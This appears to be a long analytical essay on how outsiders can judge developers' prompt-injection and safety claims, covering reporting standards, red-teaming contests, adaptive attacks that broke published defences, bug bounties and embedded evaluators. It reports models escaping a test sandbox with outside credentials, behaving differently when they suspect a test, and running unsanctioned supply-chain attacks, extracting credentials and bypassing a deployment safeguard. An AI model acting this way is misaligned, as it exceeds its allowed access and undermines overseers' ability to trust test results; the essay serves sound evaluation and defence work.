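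The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's sandbox test, which Help Net Security describes. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5 in 39%. The confidence interval around 3.1% runs from about 2.4% to 4.0%, so the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could be chance, but the drop from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2 is far too large to be.

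Publishing an interval lets a reader challenge a conclusion without rerunning anything. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi disputes Anthropic's statement that internal use of the model does not double the pace of its AI research. The estimate was a factor of 1.88, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28, which does not rule out a factor above two. The objection would have been much weaker with only the 1.88 estimate.

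A published figure can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The low escape rate could partly result from the model noticing that the setting was artificial, and an outsider who reran the same scenarios could get the same 3.1% for the same reason. A reproduced figure may therefore still be a poor guide to how the agent acts in real use.

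OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own tests. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added a statement to the card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The warning is about alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as its developer intends, but it also applies to tests for prompt injection.

### What reporting standards would add

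Several groups have drawn up standard formats for the missing details. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that combines information about a test, how it was run and the model into one record, so readers can trace a score to the exact measurement. For instance, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of a particular 500-question version of that test. Readers need to be able to trace a prompt injection rate in the same way.

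Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, test and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed for reproduction, such as the prompt template or the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Where both a developer and a third party had reported results, the third parties had filled in 16.6% of these fields, while the developers, who know their own settings best, had filled in 0.0%.

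Independent second results are also rare, as only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairings of model and test. Where more than one organisation had reported the same measure, 51.9% of the groups of results showed a disagreement above the researchers' 5% threshold. Different setups can explain such gaps without anyone having made a mistake, but a reader who has only the developer's number cannot assume that a second tester would have found the same.

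These percentages come largely from general benchmarks rather than attacks on agents. The data also come from a community repository, so some blanks may be details that developers published but contributors didn't copy over. But the settings the system checks for are easy to record. A record of an agent test would also need to include the active safeguards, the number of attempts per scenario and the variety of the attacks.

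*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template for reporting the context of an audit. It argues that details other than the technical method also shape the result, so it asks auditors to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Samadi scores the documents, giving each of eight categories a mark from 0 to 4. The category with the most weight, 18 of the 100 points, covers safeguards and the risk that remains after them. A developer that only lists its protections as product features scores low in this category. A separate label rates confidence in the evidence as high, medium or low. A system card that explains its methods well could still receive only medium confidence, because the key evidence stays inside the company. The separate label is useful because, with a single score, good writing could make up for evidence that outsiders can't inspect.

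None of this helps if developers don't fill in the forms. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have not adopted documentation in the past when they had to enter everything by hand, and they designed their system to draw on existing records and accept partial ones. That should make it easier to adopt, but it also lets developers take part while leaving awkward fields blank.

### The case for keeping attacks secret

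Developers have two good reasons not to publish their attack sets. Attackers could copy the working prompt injections, and many products may share the same weakness. Publication also makes the test less reliable, because the attacks can end up in the training data of later models, which may learn to recognise those examples without becoming safer against new ones. AAIMES Network accepts both reasons and suggests withholding a large proportion of a test set, because a developer can use even a partial release to generate similar training examples.

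But these reasons apply almost only to the text of the attacks. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning the product version, the number of attempts per scenario, the definition of success or the margin of error. Knowing that 1,000 attacks came from 40 templates doesn't help an attacker much either, provided the developer doesn't describe the templates. Readers need these facts to work out what 1.4% or zero means. Naming the active safeguards is riskier, since details of a filter can help people evade it, but "both input filters on, default settings" reveals little.

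AAIMES Network recommends disclosing the attacks in different levels of detail to different audiences. The public would get a description of how the evaluator built and checked the attacks, perhaps with invented examples. Trusted bodies such as government institutes could receive more sensitive material under controls, and the product's developer would get the full findings so that it could fix the flaws. Samadi's rubric fits this approach because it gives partial credit for a redaction when the developer explains what it withheld and why.

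Full public reporting would fix ambiguous wording and incomplete protocols, two of the three main failures that Chaudhury found, but it would not give outsiders access to the test. Readers would know exactly what the developer claims to have done, but they would still have to trust that it did so and reported the result honestly. Only someone who has the attacks and can run them against the same version of the product can check that.

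Keeping a test secret also doesn't stop the developer that wrote it from training on it. A model trained on its developer's own attack set will get an excellent score that means little, and no outsider will see the contamination. The remedy is for the developer to state which tests it kept out of training. OpenAI partly did this in its September change to the Astra card, which identified the alignment tests it had built after training the model. The same statement about a prompt injection test would take one sentence and reveal nothing an attacker could use.

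## What testing with ordinary user access can show

An outsider who can't rerun a developer's test can still run a new one, because anyone with an account can attack the product. Suppose a researcher wants to check the claim that an email assistant ignores instructions hidden in messages. She opens two email accounts, connects the assistant to the first and sends that account an email from the second with a hidden instruction to add a calendar entry with an odd title. She asks the assistant to summarise the day's mail. If the entry turns up in the calendar, the attack worked, and it harmed nobody because she owns both accounts.

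She should also read the summary, because an assistant that refuses to open any odd-looking email would pass the calendar test but be useless to its owner. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on hardening agents, explains this problem by comparing prompt injection with jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the user's own request is harmful, so the model only has to refuse it. In a prompt injection, the user's request is fine, but the hidden instruction is in data that the agent needs.

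### One success and a hundred failures

If the calendar entry appears even once, the claim that nobody can hijack the assistant is false. The claim could still be false if a hundred different emails all fail, because another email might work. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that experiments can't prove a defence robust and can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

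A claim about a rate is harder to refute, because a developer that says its agent blocks 99% of injections has already conceded that some get through. If the true success rate were 1%, five or more successes in 100 independent attempts would happen in only about one in 300 tests, so a researcher who got five would have good evidence against the figure. But the developer could reply, perhaps correctly, that her attacks were harder than the ones it used to calculate the figure. If the developer never described those attacks, outsiders can't determine whether it is right.

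Other people will also want to see the attack work again. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran attacks that had succeeded in a public contest, and some failed the second time on the same model. At least half of the attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again. A researcher whose attack succeeds once should send the same email 20 times and report how many attempts succeed.

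A run of failed attacks may show only that the attackers were weak. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 simulated tasks, each containing a planted instruction to use a tool unrelated to the user's request. AI models wrote and revised the attacks. Three weaker Gemini models, with 150 tries per task, could not break Gemini 4 Argon on any of the 100. The 3/*n* formula would put the share of breakable tasks below 3%. But when Argon wrote the attacks, it broke 13 tasks within 150 tries and 34 within 320. The model under attack was the same in both tests, so the 3% bound applied only to the weaker attackers.

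(The 34% is not a rate for Google's products. The researchers had switched off the safeguards outside the model, and the planted instructions asked for nothing obviously harmful, which gives a model less reason to be suspicious.)

### Fixed test sets

The cheapest way to test an agent is with a fixed set of scenarios and injected texts, such as AgentDojo.

Fixed sets of attacks work well for exposing weak agents. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), researchers tested two coding products with 30 standard injections hidden in places such as emails, files and web pages. Seven injections succeeded against Codex (23.3%) and five against Claude Code (16.7%). With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance, and Claude Code also completed much less of its users' work. But either result is enough to refute a claim that the product is immune, and customers use both products.

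A good score means much less. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a simple defence made of two filters, one on what the agent sends to a tool and one on what the tool returns. It achieved perfect security on four public test sets, including AgentDojo. The researchers concluded that the test sets were too easy and called for stronger ones with adaptive attacks.

According to Kurakin and colleagues, the early fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Researchers keep writing new sets of attacks. *INFUSE* (2026), for example, covers agents that work in a terminal and can run code, use the network and access version control. It criticises earlier sets for covering only one agent setting.

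### Twelve defences and attackers who knew how they worked

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored attacks to the designs of 12 published defences. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers used several automated methods, in which a program proposes an attack, measures how well it worked and tries again. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

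| Type of defence | Name | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Extra instructions to the model | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
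| Check that relies on a secret | MELON | 95% |
| Check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Attacks succeeded far less often in fixed tests. The success rate of AgentDojo's own attacks was as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2%. On a selected group of scenarios, the fixed attack broke none and the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively broke every scenario.

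The figures don't transfer directly to commercial agents. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks rather than prompt injection, and the researchers used different tests for different defences, so the defences can't be ranked from the table. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. When they attacked the detectors, their program had access to each detector's confidence score, which an ordinary user of a finished product usually can't see. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

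The researchers attacked MELON twice. Their search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Secrecy therefore helped MELON a little, but an outsider who doesn't know how a product's safeguards work will probably underestimate what a better-informed attacker could do.

### The 2025 competition

A single researcher may be bad at writing attacks. Competitions reduce this problem by paying many people to try. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that ran on the security firm Gray Swan's platform from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan's event page, *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, lists a prize pool of $171,800 from the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

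Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their own rules. The agents ran on 22 models, whose names the organisers hid, and used simulated tools in 44 scenarios. In one, the attacker tried to get an assistant to hand over another patient's medical records. An automated judge first decided whether an attempt had succeeded, and participants could appeal to human experts at the British and American government institutes. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of violation.

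The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* gives a range of 1.5% to 6.7% across the models. This fits the totals, since 62,000 out of 1.8 million is 3.4%. But Zou and colleagues also report an overall rate of 12.7%, with 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. The average can't be 12.7% if no model exceeded 6.7%, so these rates must be counted differently. The gap between indirect and direct attacks is large enough that it probably holds under either method of counting.

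The organisers then ran 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, two of which, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the contest. With one try, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten tries, they succeeded in nearly all of the scenarios for most models. An attack that an outsider develops on one product therefore has a fair chance of working on another.

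### The successor competition on indirect prompt injection

The 13-model contest that NIST helped to analyse was a successor to this one. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it, with $40,000 in prizes. Its 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a screen. Dziemian and colleagues report that 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts succeeded.

An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, didn't reveal this in its final reply to the user. In one scenario, an agent checking a user's inbox marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, so a customer who judges the agent by its replies would see nothing wrong.

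Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also counted how many scenarios each model failed at least once, a kind of figure missing from Anthropic's 1.4% result for Opus 4.5. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, about a third, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Opus 4.5 was therefore less resistant to a determined group of people than the 0.5% rate alone might suggest.

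Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, which is too strong, because most of the models ran with extended thinking turned off and some attackers are better than the participants. They use the term because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Real attackers usually know less. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of the same Claude model in coding environments by Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade. Shade succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt and 63.0% of the time within a hundred attempts.

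The successes were also less varied than their number suggests, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates. Of the successful texts, 63 were almost identical versions of one template, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Outsiders can download the test environment and try their own attacks in it. They can't fully check the published rates, because the organisers released only 95 attacks, all of them against Alibaba's Qwen. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models, and the British and American institutes received everything. Restricting the public release limits misuse, but sharing attacks with developers lets them train against those attacks before the next round.

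The contest has since run several more times, and newer models do much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell for 45% of the attacks collected from the first contest. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks carried over from the arena now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Some of this improvement may come from familiarity with this kind of attack. Argon, one of these recent models, still failed 34 of the 100 tasks in Google DeepMind's own test.

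### Gray Swan's clients

Gray Swan, which organises these contests, has a commercial interest in their results. *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, an article in a Bosnian-language regional edition of Forbes, reports that the firm sells security services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The firm also uses contest data to train Shade and a commercial guardrail called Cygnal, so it profits when people believe that agents need more protection.

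A firm that wants to please its clients would report low failure rates, but one that wants to sell guardrails would report high ones. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which should have stopped anyone from favouring a sponsor, and they reported that every model had failed at least once. The choice of scenarios is a bigger worry, because developers helped design those on indirect prompt injection, and a firm that depends on their business might avoid a scenario that would embarrass all of them.

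### Defences since *The Attacker Moves Second*

Nasr and colleagues mention that training a model against attacks that keep adapting as it trains has worked in image recognition. OpenAI now does something similar with its internal attacker, GPT-Red. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI rewards GPT-Red when it makes another model fail, and rewards the other models when they resist and still finish their task. OpenAI says its earlier models are "highly vulnerable" to GPT-Red.

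Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that, in a copy of the arena Dziemian and colleagues describe, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it had not trained on, while human attackers succeeded in only a small share. One technique worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10%. This looks like real progress, but outsiders can't repeat the test because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private for fear of misuse.

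PIPETTE takes a related approach on small open models and rewards the attacking program for finding new techniques. Help Net Security reports that off-the-shelf attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that could rewrite their injections about 250 times broke up to 10% of 40 known weak spots. Even 10% is a good result for a small model. The agent also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before.

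Another strategy accepts that the model will sometimes obey an injection and restricts what it can do. Progent, for instance, checks every tool call against a set of rules. The attacker then has to find a harmful action that the rules allow, which is harder than persuading the model to take one. Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers had tested such defences mostly on fixed attacks, the same method that had made the 12 broken defences look strong. So they attacked Progent with a text written to get around it. Progent cut the average success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They used one weak model and one handwritten template, and they don't claim to have shown that Progent is robust.

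*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern across nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in the surrounding application, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. But the attacks were meant to extract secrets that the researchers had planted, and a program can spot a known secret in a reply far more easily than it can recognise a payment the user didn't want.

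None of these papers offers a safeguard that a customer could rely on alone. *SecOPD* (2026), which presents another training method, says that no defence should count as complete protection and recommends combining several. This is good engineering advice, but combining defences makes it harder for an outsider to tell which of them is working.

### What a user account hides

The researcher whose hidden instruction failed cannot tell why from what she sees as a user. A filter may have removed the email before the model read it, the model may have read the instruction and ignored it, or the model may have obeyed and a fixed rule blocked the action. If the filter is the only protection, a new wording might get past it.

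Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's cloud service with its outside defences on, and broke six of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries each. In their main experiment, with those defences off, a version of the same attacker broke about 89% of the tasks within 150 tries. The tasks and the number of tries also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the defences helped. Google could test this by running the same tasks with the defences on and off, which an ordinary user can't do.

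She can make some progress by testing the underlying model directly, if the developer sells access to it. If a malicious email works on the model alone but not on the assistant, something else in the product is probably helping. Even then, she can't be sure the assistant runs on the same version of the model.

Unannounced updates also make test results hard to interpret. If an attack works on Monday and fails on Thursday, the developer may have fixed the flaw, blocked that exact wording or changed something unrelated. It may also have changed nothing, since the same attack can fail by chance. Repeating the attack many times on both days would at least rule out chance. It would help much more if the product displayed a version number for the whole agent and the developer changed it with every update to a filter or an instruction.

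Usage limits restrict how many attacks an outsider can try. In Google DeepMind's experiment, 320 tries on each of 100 tasks meant up to 32,000 attempts against one model. On an account that allowed 50 agent tasks a day, the same test would take up to 640 days, and the product would have changed many times before it ended. A developer's agent can therefore look secure partly because outside researchers can't make many attempts. Usage limits also slow down real attackers, but an attacker who emails a million people gets a million attempts without using an account.

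Account suspensions and hidden restrictions can also distort the results. A tester who keeps sending injections to an assistant behaves as a criminal would, so automated monitoring may flag her account. If the developer suspends it, the test ends early. If the developer quietly applies stricter filters to it, her results will make the product look safer than it is for other customers. A careful tester should repeat a few attacks from a fresh account, if the terms of service allow it.

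Outsiders also usually see less of the model's reasoning. When Kurakin and colleagues let one of the weaker attackers read Argon's reasoning, the attacker broke eight of the 100 tasks, compared with none when the reasoning was hidden.

User access has an advantage over many inside tests because the outsider attacks the complete product with its normal settings. A developer's figure for a model without safeguards may be of little use to a customer, but an outsider who hijacks a calendar has shown a weakness in the product the customer bought.

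### Bug bounties

Staufer and colleagues found a bug bounty or a vulnerability disclosure programme for 18 of 30 agents. A bounty pays for reports of flaws, while a disclosure programme may offer only a way to submit them. The count doesn't show which flaws these programmes cover. For example, a company may pay for reports of a flaw that lets someone log in as another user, but not for reports that an email can hijack its agent.

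The marketing blog Digital Applied (2026) reports that OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 for problems such as prompt injection, data theft through agents and harmful autonomous actions, separate from its older security bounty for traditional flaws. The blog gives the new programme's reproduction threshold as 50%. If this means that an attack has to work at least half the time, the programme excludes an attack that works one time in five, even though a criminal could send it repeatedly.

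Some programmes don't involve the real product. The contest platform Huntr tells participants that its targets are sandboxed simulations and that it will ban anyone who aims aggressive automated tools at its infrastructure. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) says that one purpose of its contest was to let people try attacks in a safe but realistic setting. Such contests help train attackers and collect techniques, but a customer learns very little about the product from a failure to break the simulation.

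A bounty on the product itself is better evidence than the earlier contests, which used scenarios built for the contest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a three-week public bounty by Gray Swan on prompt injection against production agent harnesses. Reflection is sponsoring the bounty with other developers and has entered its own model, Beam.

Companies sometimes use a prize as advertising. TechRadar's *This security company is offering $10,000* reports that Cato Networks will pay $10,000 to each of the first three people who compromise a workflow protected by AgentSense, its tool for guarding agents. A successful entry would show that AgentSense can fail, but an unclaimed prize could mean that few skilled people entered or that they could earn more elsewhere. An unclaimed prize would be more informative if Cato also published the number of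 participants and attempts, the settings, and the rules for what counted as a compromise.

### Legal protection for good-faith researchers

A researcher who tests a product without an invitation takes a personal risk. If the terms of service forbid attempts to get around safeguards, she breaks the contract even if her purpose is research, and anti-hacking laws may also apply, depending on the country. She may also lose an account that she needs for other work. Because of these risks, some people will decide not to test, and others will keep their results to themselves. The public record then contains fewer failures than researchers have found, which makes products look safer than they are.

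The usual proposal is a safe harbour, in which a developer promises in advance not to sue researchers who follow certain rules. The rules might require them to use only their own accounts and data, avoid damage and give the developer time to fix a flaw before they publish. A promise not to sue has limited use to researchers if the developer can still close their accounts, so a good safe harbour also protects or restores access. An independent body could decide who qualifies, since a developer that picks its own critics may leave out the harshest ones.

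The protection would depend on what people do, not what they call themselves. This addresses developers' reasonable objection that criminals would claim to be researchers, because anyone who steals a stranger's email has broken the rules. A harder problem is that an agent's actions often involve other companies. If a researcher's test email passes through one company's mail service and makes the agent open another company's website, the agent's developer can't promise that neither company will object. The researcher can avoid this by hosting the mail server and the website herself, but then she isn't testing the agent with the services its customers use.

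## What evaluators with inside access test and leave out

A developer can remove most of the obstacles that face a researcher with an ordinary account by lifting the usage limits, promising not to suspend her, explaining how the safeguards fit together and switching them off one at a time. A few organisations now test AI systems on terms like these, and they can check claims that no ordinary user could. But most of their work is on what a model might do wrong on its own or help a criminal do, and much less is on whether a stranger's email can hijack a customer's agent.

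### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

An exception came in July 2025, when CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent by arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that early access helped CAISI's team understand the product's architecture. The team later attacked the public version.

CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session, and to impersonate the user on other websites the user had logged in to. Other protections at first made the flaws look useless, but CAISI got past those protections by combining the flaws with an agent hijacking attack. The combined attack worked about half the time, so an attacker with five independent attempts would have had about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI says that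 CAISI reported the attacks immediately and that the company fixed the problem within one business day.

According to OpenAI, CAISI initially thought the flaws could not be exploited, while CyberScoop attributes this view to OpenAI's engineers. The difference matters a little because a developer that dismisses a flaw as harmless may leave it in the product. In either version, a tester who stopped at the first assessment would have reported both bugs as harmless.

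Customers benefit from the fix, but they can't learn from it how many similar flaws remain. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts behind the 50% or say whether CAISI attacked the repaired product. It is also unclear how much the early access helped. Since CAISI attacked the released version, a skilled outsider could in principle have found the same chain with an ordinary account. The team's expertise may have mattered more, because finding the chain required specialists in both traditional cybersecurity and AI agents.

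FAR.AI, another outside group, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent and found only three partial vulnerabilities, VentureBeat reports. But it criticized OpenAI's heavy reliance on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which it considered a potential single point of failure if an attacker compromised the monitoring. This criticism is more useful to a customer than the number of vulnerabilities.

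Tests of a whole product are also hard to do well, which may be one reason they are rare. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a system to several agents working together adds more sources of variation to the result.

### Switching off safeguards one at a time

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received much deeper access to OpenAI's systems. From May 2025 it tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, model versions without certain guardrails, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off selected safeguards so the testers could probe the others separately,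 and disabled the system that bans accounts for suspicious behaviour.

This kind of access would let the researcher with the calendar invitation find out why her attack failed. If an attack fails with a filter on and works with it off, the filter stopped the attack. The tester can then look for wordings that get past the filter, and separately test how well the model resists attacks without it.

The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack it again. UK AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the most useful came from testing the product from end to end, which exposed configurations where harmful material could enter or leave without triggering moderation. Testing the model or the filters alone would probably have missed these flaws, because they lay in how OpenAI had connected the parts.

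According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful requests, and they triggered many moderation flags while developing it. OpenAI argues that a real attacker would therefore probably lose the account before finishing. That argument depends on a safeguard that was off during the test. It holds only if OpenAI acts on the flags quickly and the attacker can't open new accounts, and the testers' results against the other safeguards don't show whether either condition is met.

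The project was also narrow, testing jailbreaks by users but not prompt injection. A company that wants an agent to read its customers' messages can take some comfort from how OpenAI worked with the institute, but the result doesn't show whether the agent would resist instructions hidden in those messages.

### GPT-6 Astra without its cyber classifiers

On 28 September 2026, UK AISI published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, which found that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than previous OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software to harm everyone who installs it. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked the models to do this,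 and the targets were outside the scope of their task.

The institute ran this test with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. These are guardrails that detect and block dangerous hacking activity. In its account of an earlier series of tests in July, UK AISI explains that it disables them to measure what a model can do by itself, and that developers allow this because it is a trusted testing partner. It adds that those conditions don't reflect how the public gets the models.

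The 29.2% therefore describes a model in one simulated setting, and the rate for the finished product depends on the missing classifiers. If they caught 99% of these attacks, about 0.3% of runs would still end in a completed attack, and if they caught half, 14.6% would. The classifiers might work well against a user who openly asks for help with hacking but poorly against an agent that starts hacking in the middle of an ordinary job. OpenAI and the institute could find out by running the same simulation with the classifiers on and publishing both rates.

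The rate without classifiers still matters to a buyer, because filters sometimes fail, and a failure does less damage when the product depends on them less. The comparison between the two models is also useful, since a jump from 6.3% to 29.2% is hard to explain as chance unless the number of runs was very small.

Other tests of the same model had the opposite result. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, describes a simulation with 54,218 tasks for Astra, which led to 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a deployment script to get around a production safeguard. Socket concludes that Astra behaved better in the tested settings, but that this doesn't establish that it will stay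 within its limits everywhere. Because the two tests rank Astra and Sol differently, a reader who saw only one could rank them wrongly for the setting they cared about.

Switching off safeguards can also make the test dangerous. In July, agents in one of UK AISI's cyber evaluations took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

### Time, versions, records and staff

How much an inside evaluation can reveal depends on the terms the developer sets. Time is the easiest term to compare. FAR.AI's 40 hours amount to one working week for one person. OpenAI has since agreed to let a team of six from Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, work inside the company for four months. That comes to about 4,000 hours if all six work full time. If a short test finds no flaws, the developer has learned only that the easily found ones are probably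 absent. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations, which readers can compare with a developer's terms.

Computing time limits evaluations, as staff time does. UK AISI reports that standard evaluations cap how much computing power an agent can use, and that raising the cap changes the measured capability. An evaluator with a small budget may therefore underestimate both what an agent can do and what an automated attacker can do to it.

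The evaluator also needs to know which version it is testing. UK AISI tested Astra before release, and a developer may change the model or the safeguards between such a test and the launch. CAISI avoided this problem by testing ChatGPT Agent again after its release. Some evaluations cover models that customers never use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use in their own work. Each company gave METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

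Access to internal records and systems lets an evaluator test monitoring, the safeguard that is hardest to see from outside. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, also found new vulnerabilities. UK AISI also has a team that attacks frontier companies' internal monitors.

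These exercises are strong evidence that both companies have real monitoring systems and that those systems had gaps. They don't show whether the companies protect customers equally well, because the monitors watch the companies' own agents.

Staff interviews can show whether people follow the written procedures. For example, a policy may require someone to review every serious alert within an hour, but an evaluator who asks the engineer on duty about the last three alerts on a Sunday night may learn that they waited longer. The engineer is more likely to say so if no manager is in the room, and METR wants private interviews to be a standard condition.

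### Evaluators with a desk in the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would give outside evaluators similar access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talk directly to employees. They can also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which nobody can establish by attacking a finished product.

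Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the first arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

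Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture, since evaluators may also work for its competitors. The company says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The six evaluators work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see their work.

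Fear of leaks is reasonable, because an organisation that holds secrets from several AI developers is an attractive target. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A serious leak would probably end inside access for everyone.

The ban on customer data makes prompt injection harder for evaluators to study. Successful hijackings of customers' agents would show up in the records of what those agents read and did. Without these records, evaluators have to rely on Anthropic's summaries or run their own attacks. Privacy is a good reason for the rule, but the METR team will probably learn more about Anthropic's internal agents than about the ones customers use.

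Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. It admits that the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs uses the same comparison to criticize the arrangement. He says that large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents, leaving some areas unreviewed. Krell still prefers the arrangement to nothing. His criticism is fair, but METR could answer much of it by listing what its team did and didn't examine.

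OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that each receives the access its assessment needs, which may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from September. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that access limited to what an assessment needs falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

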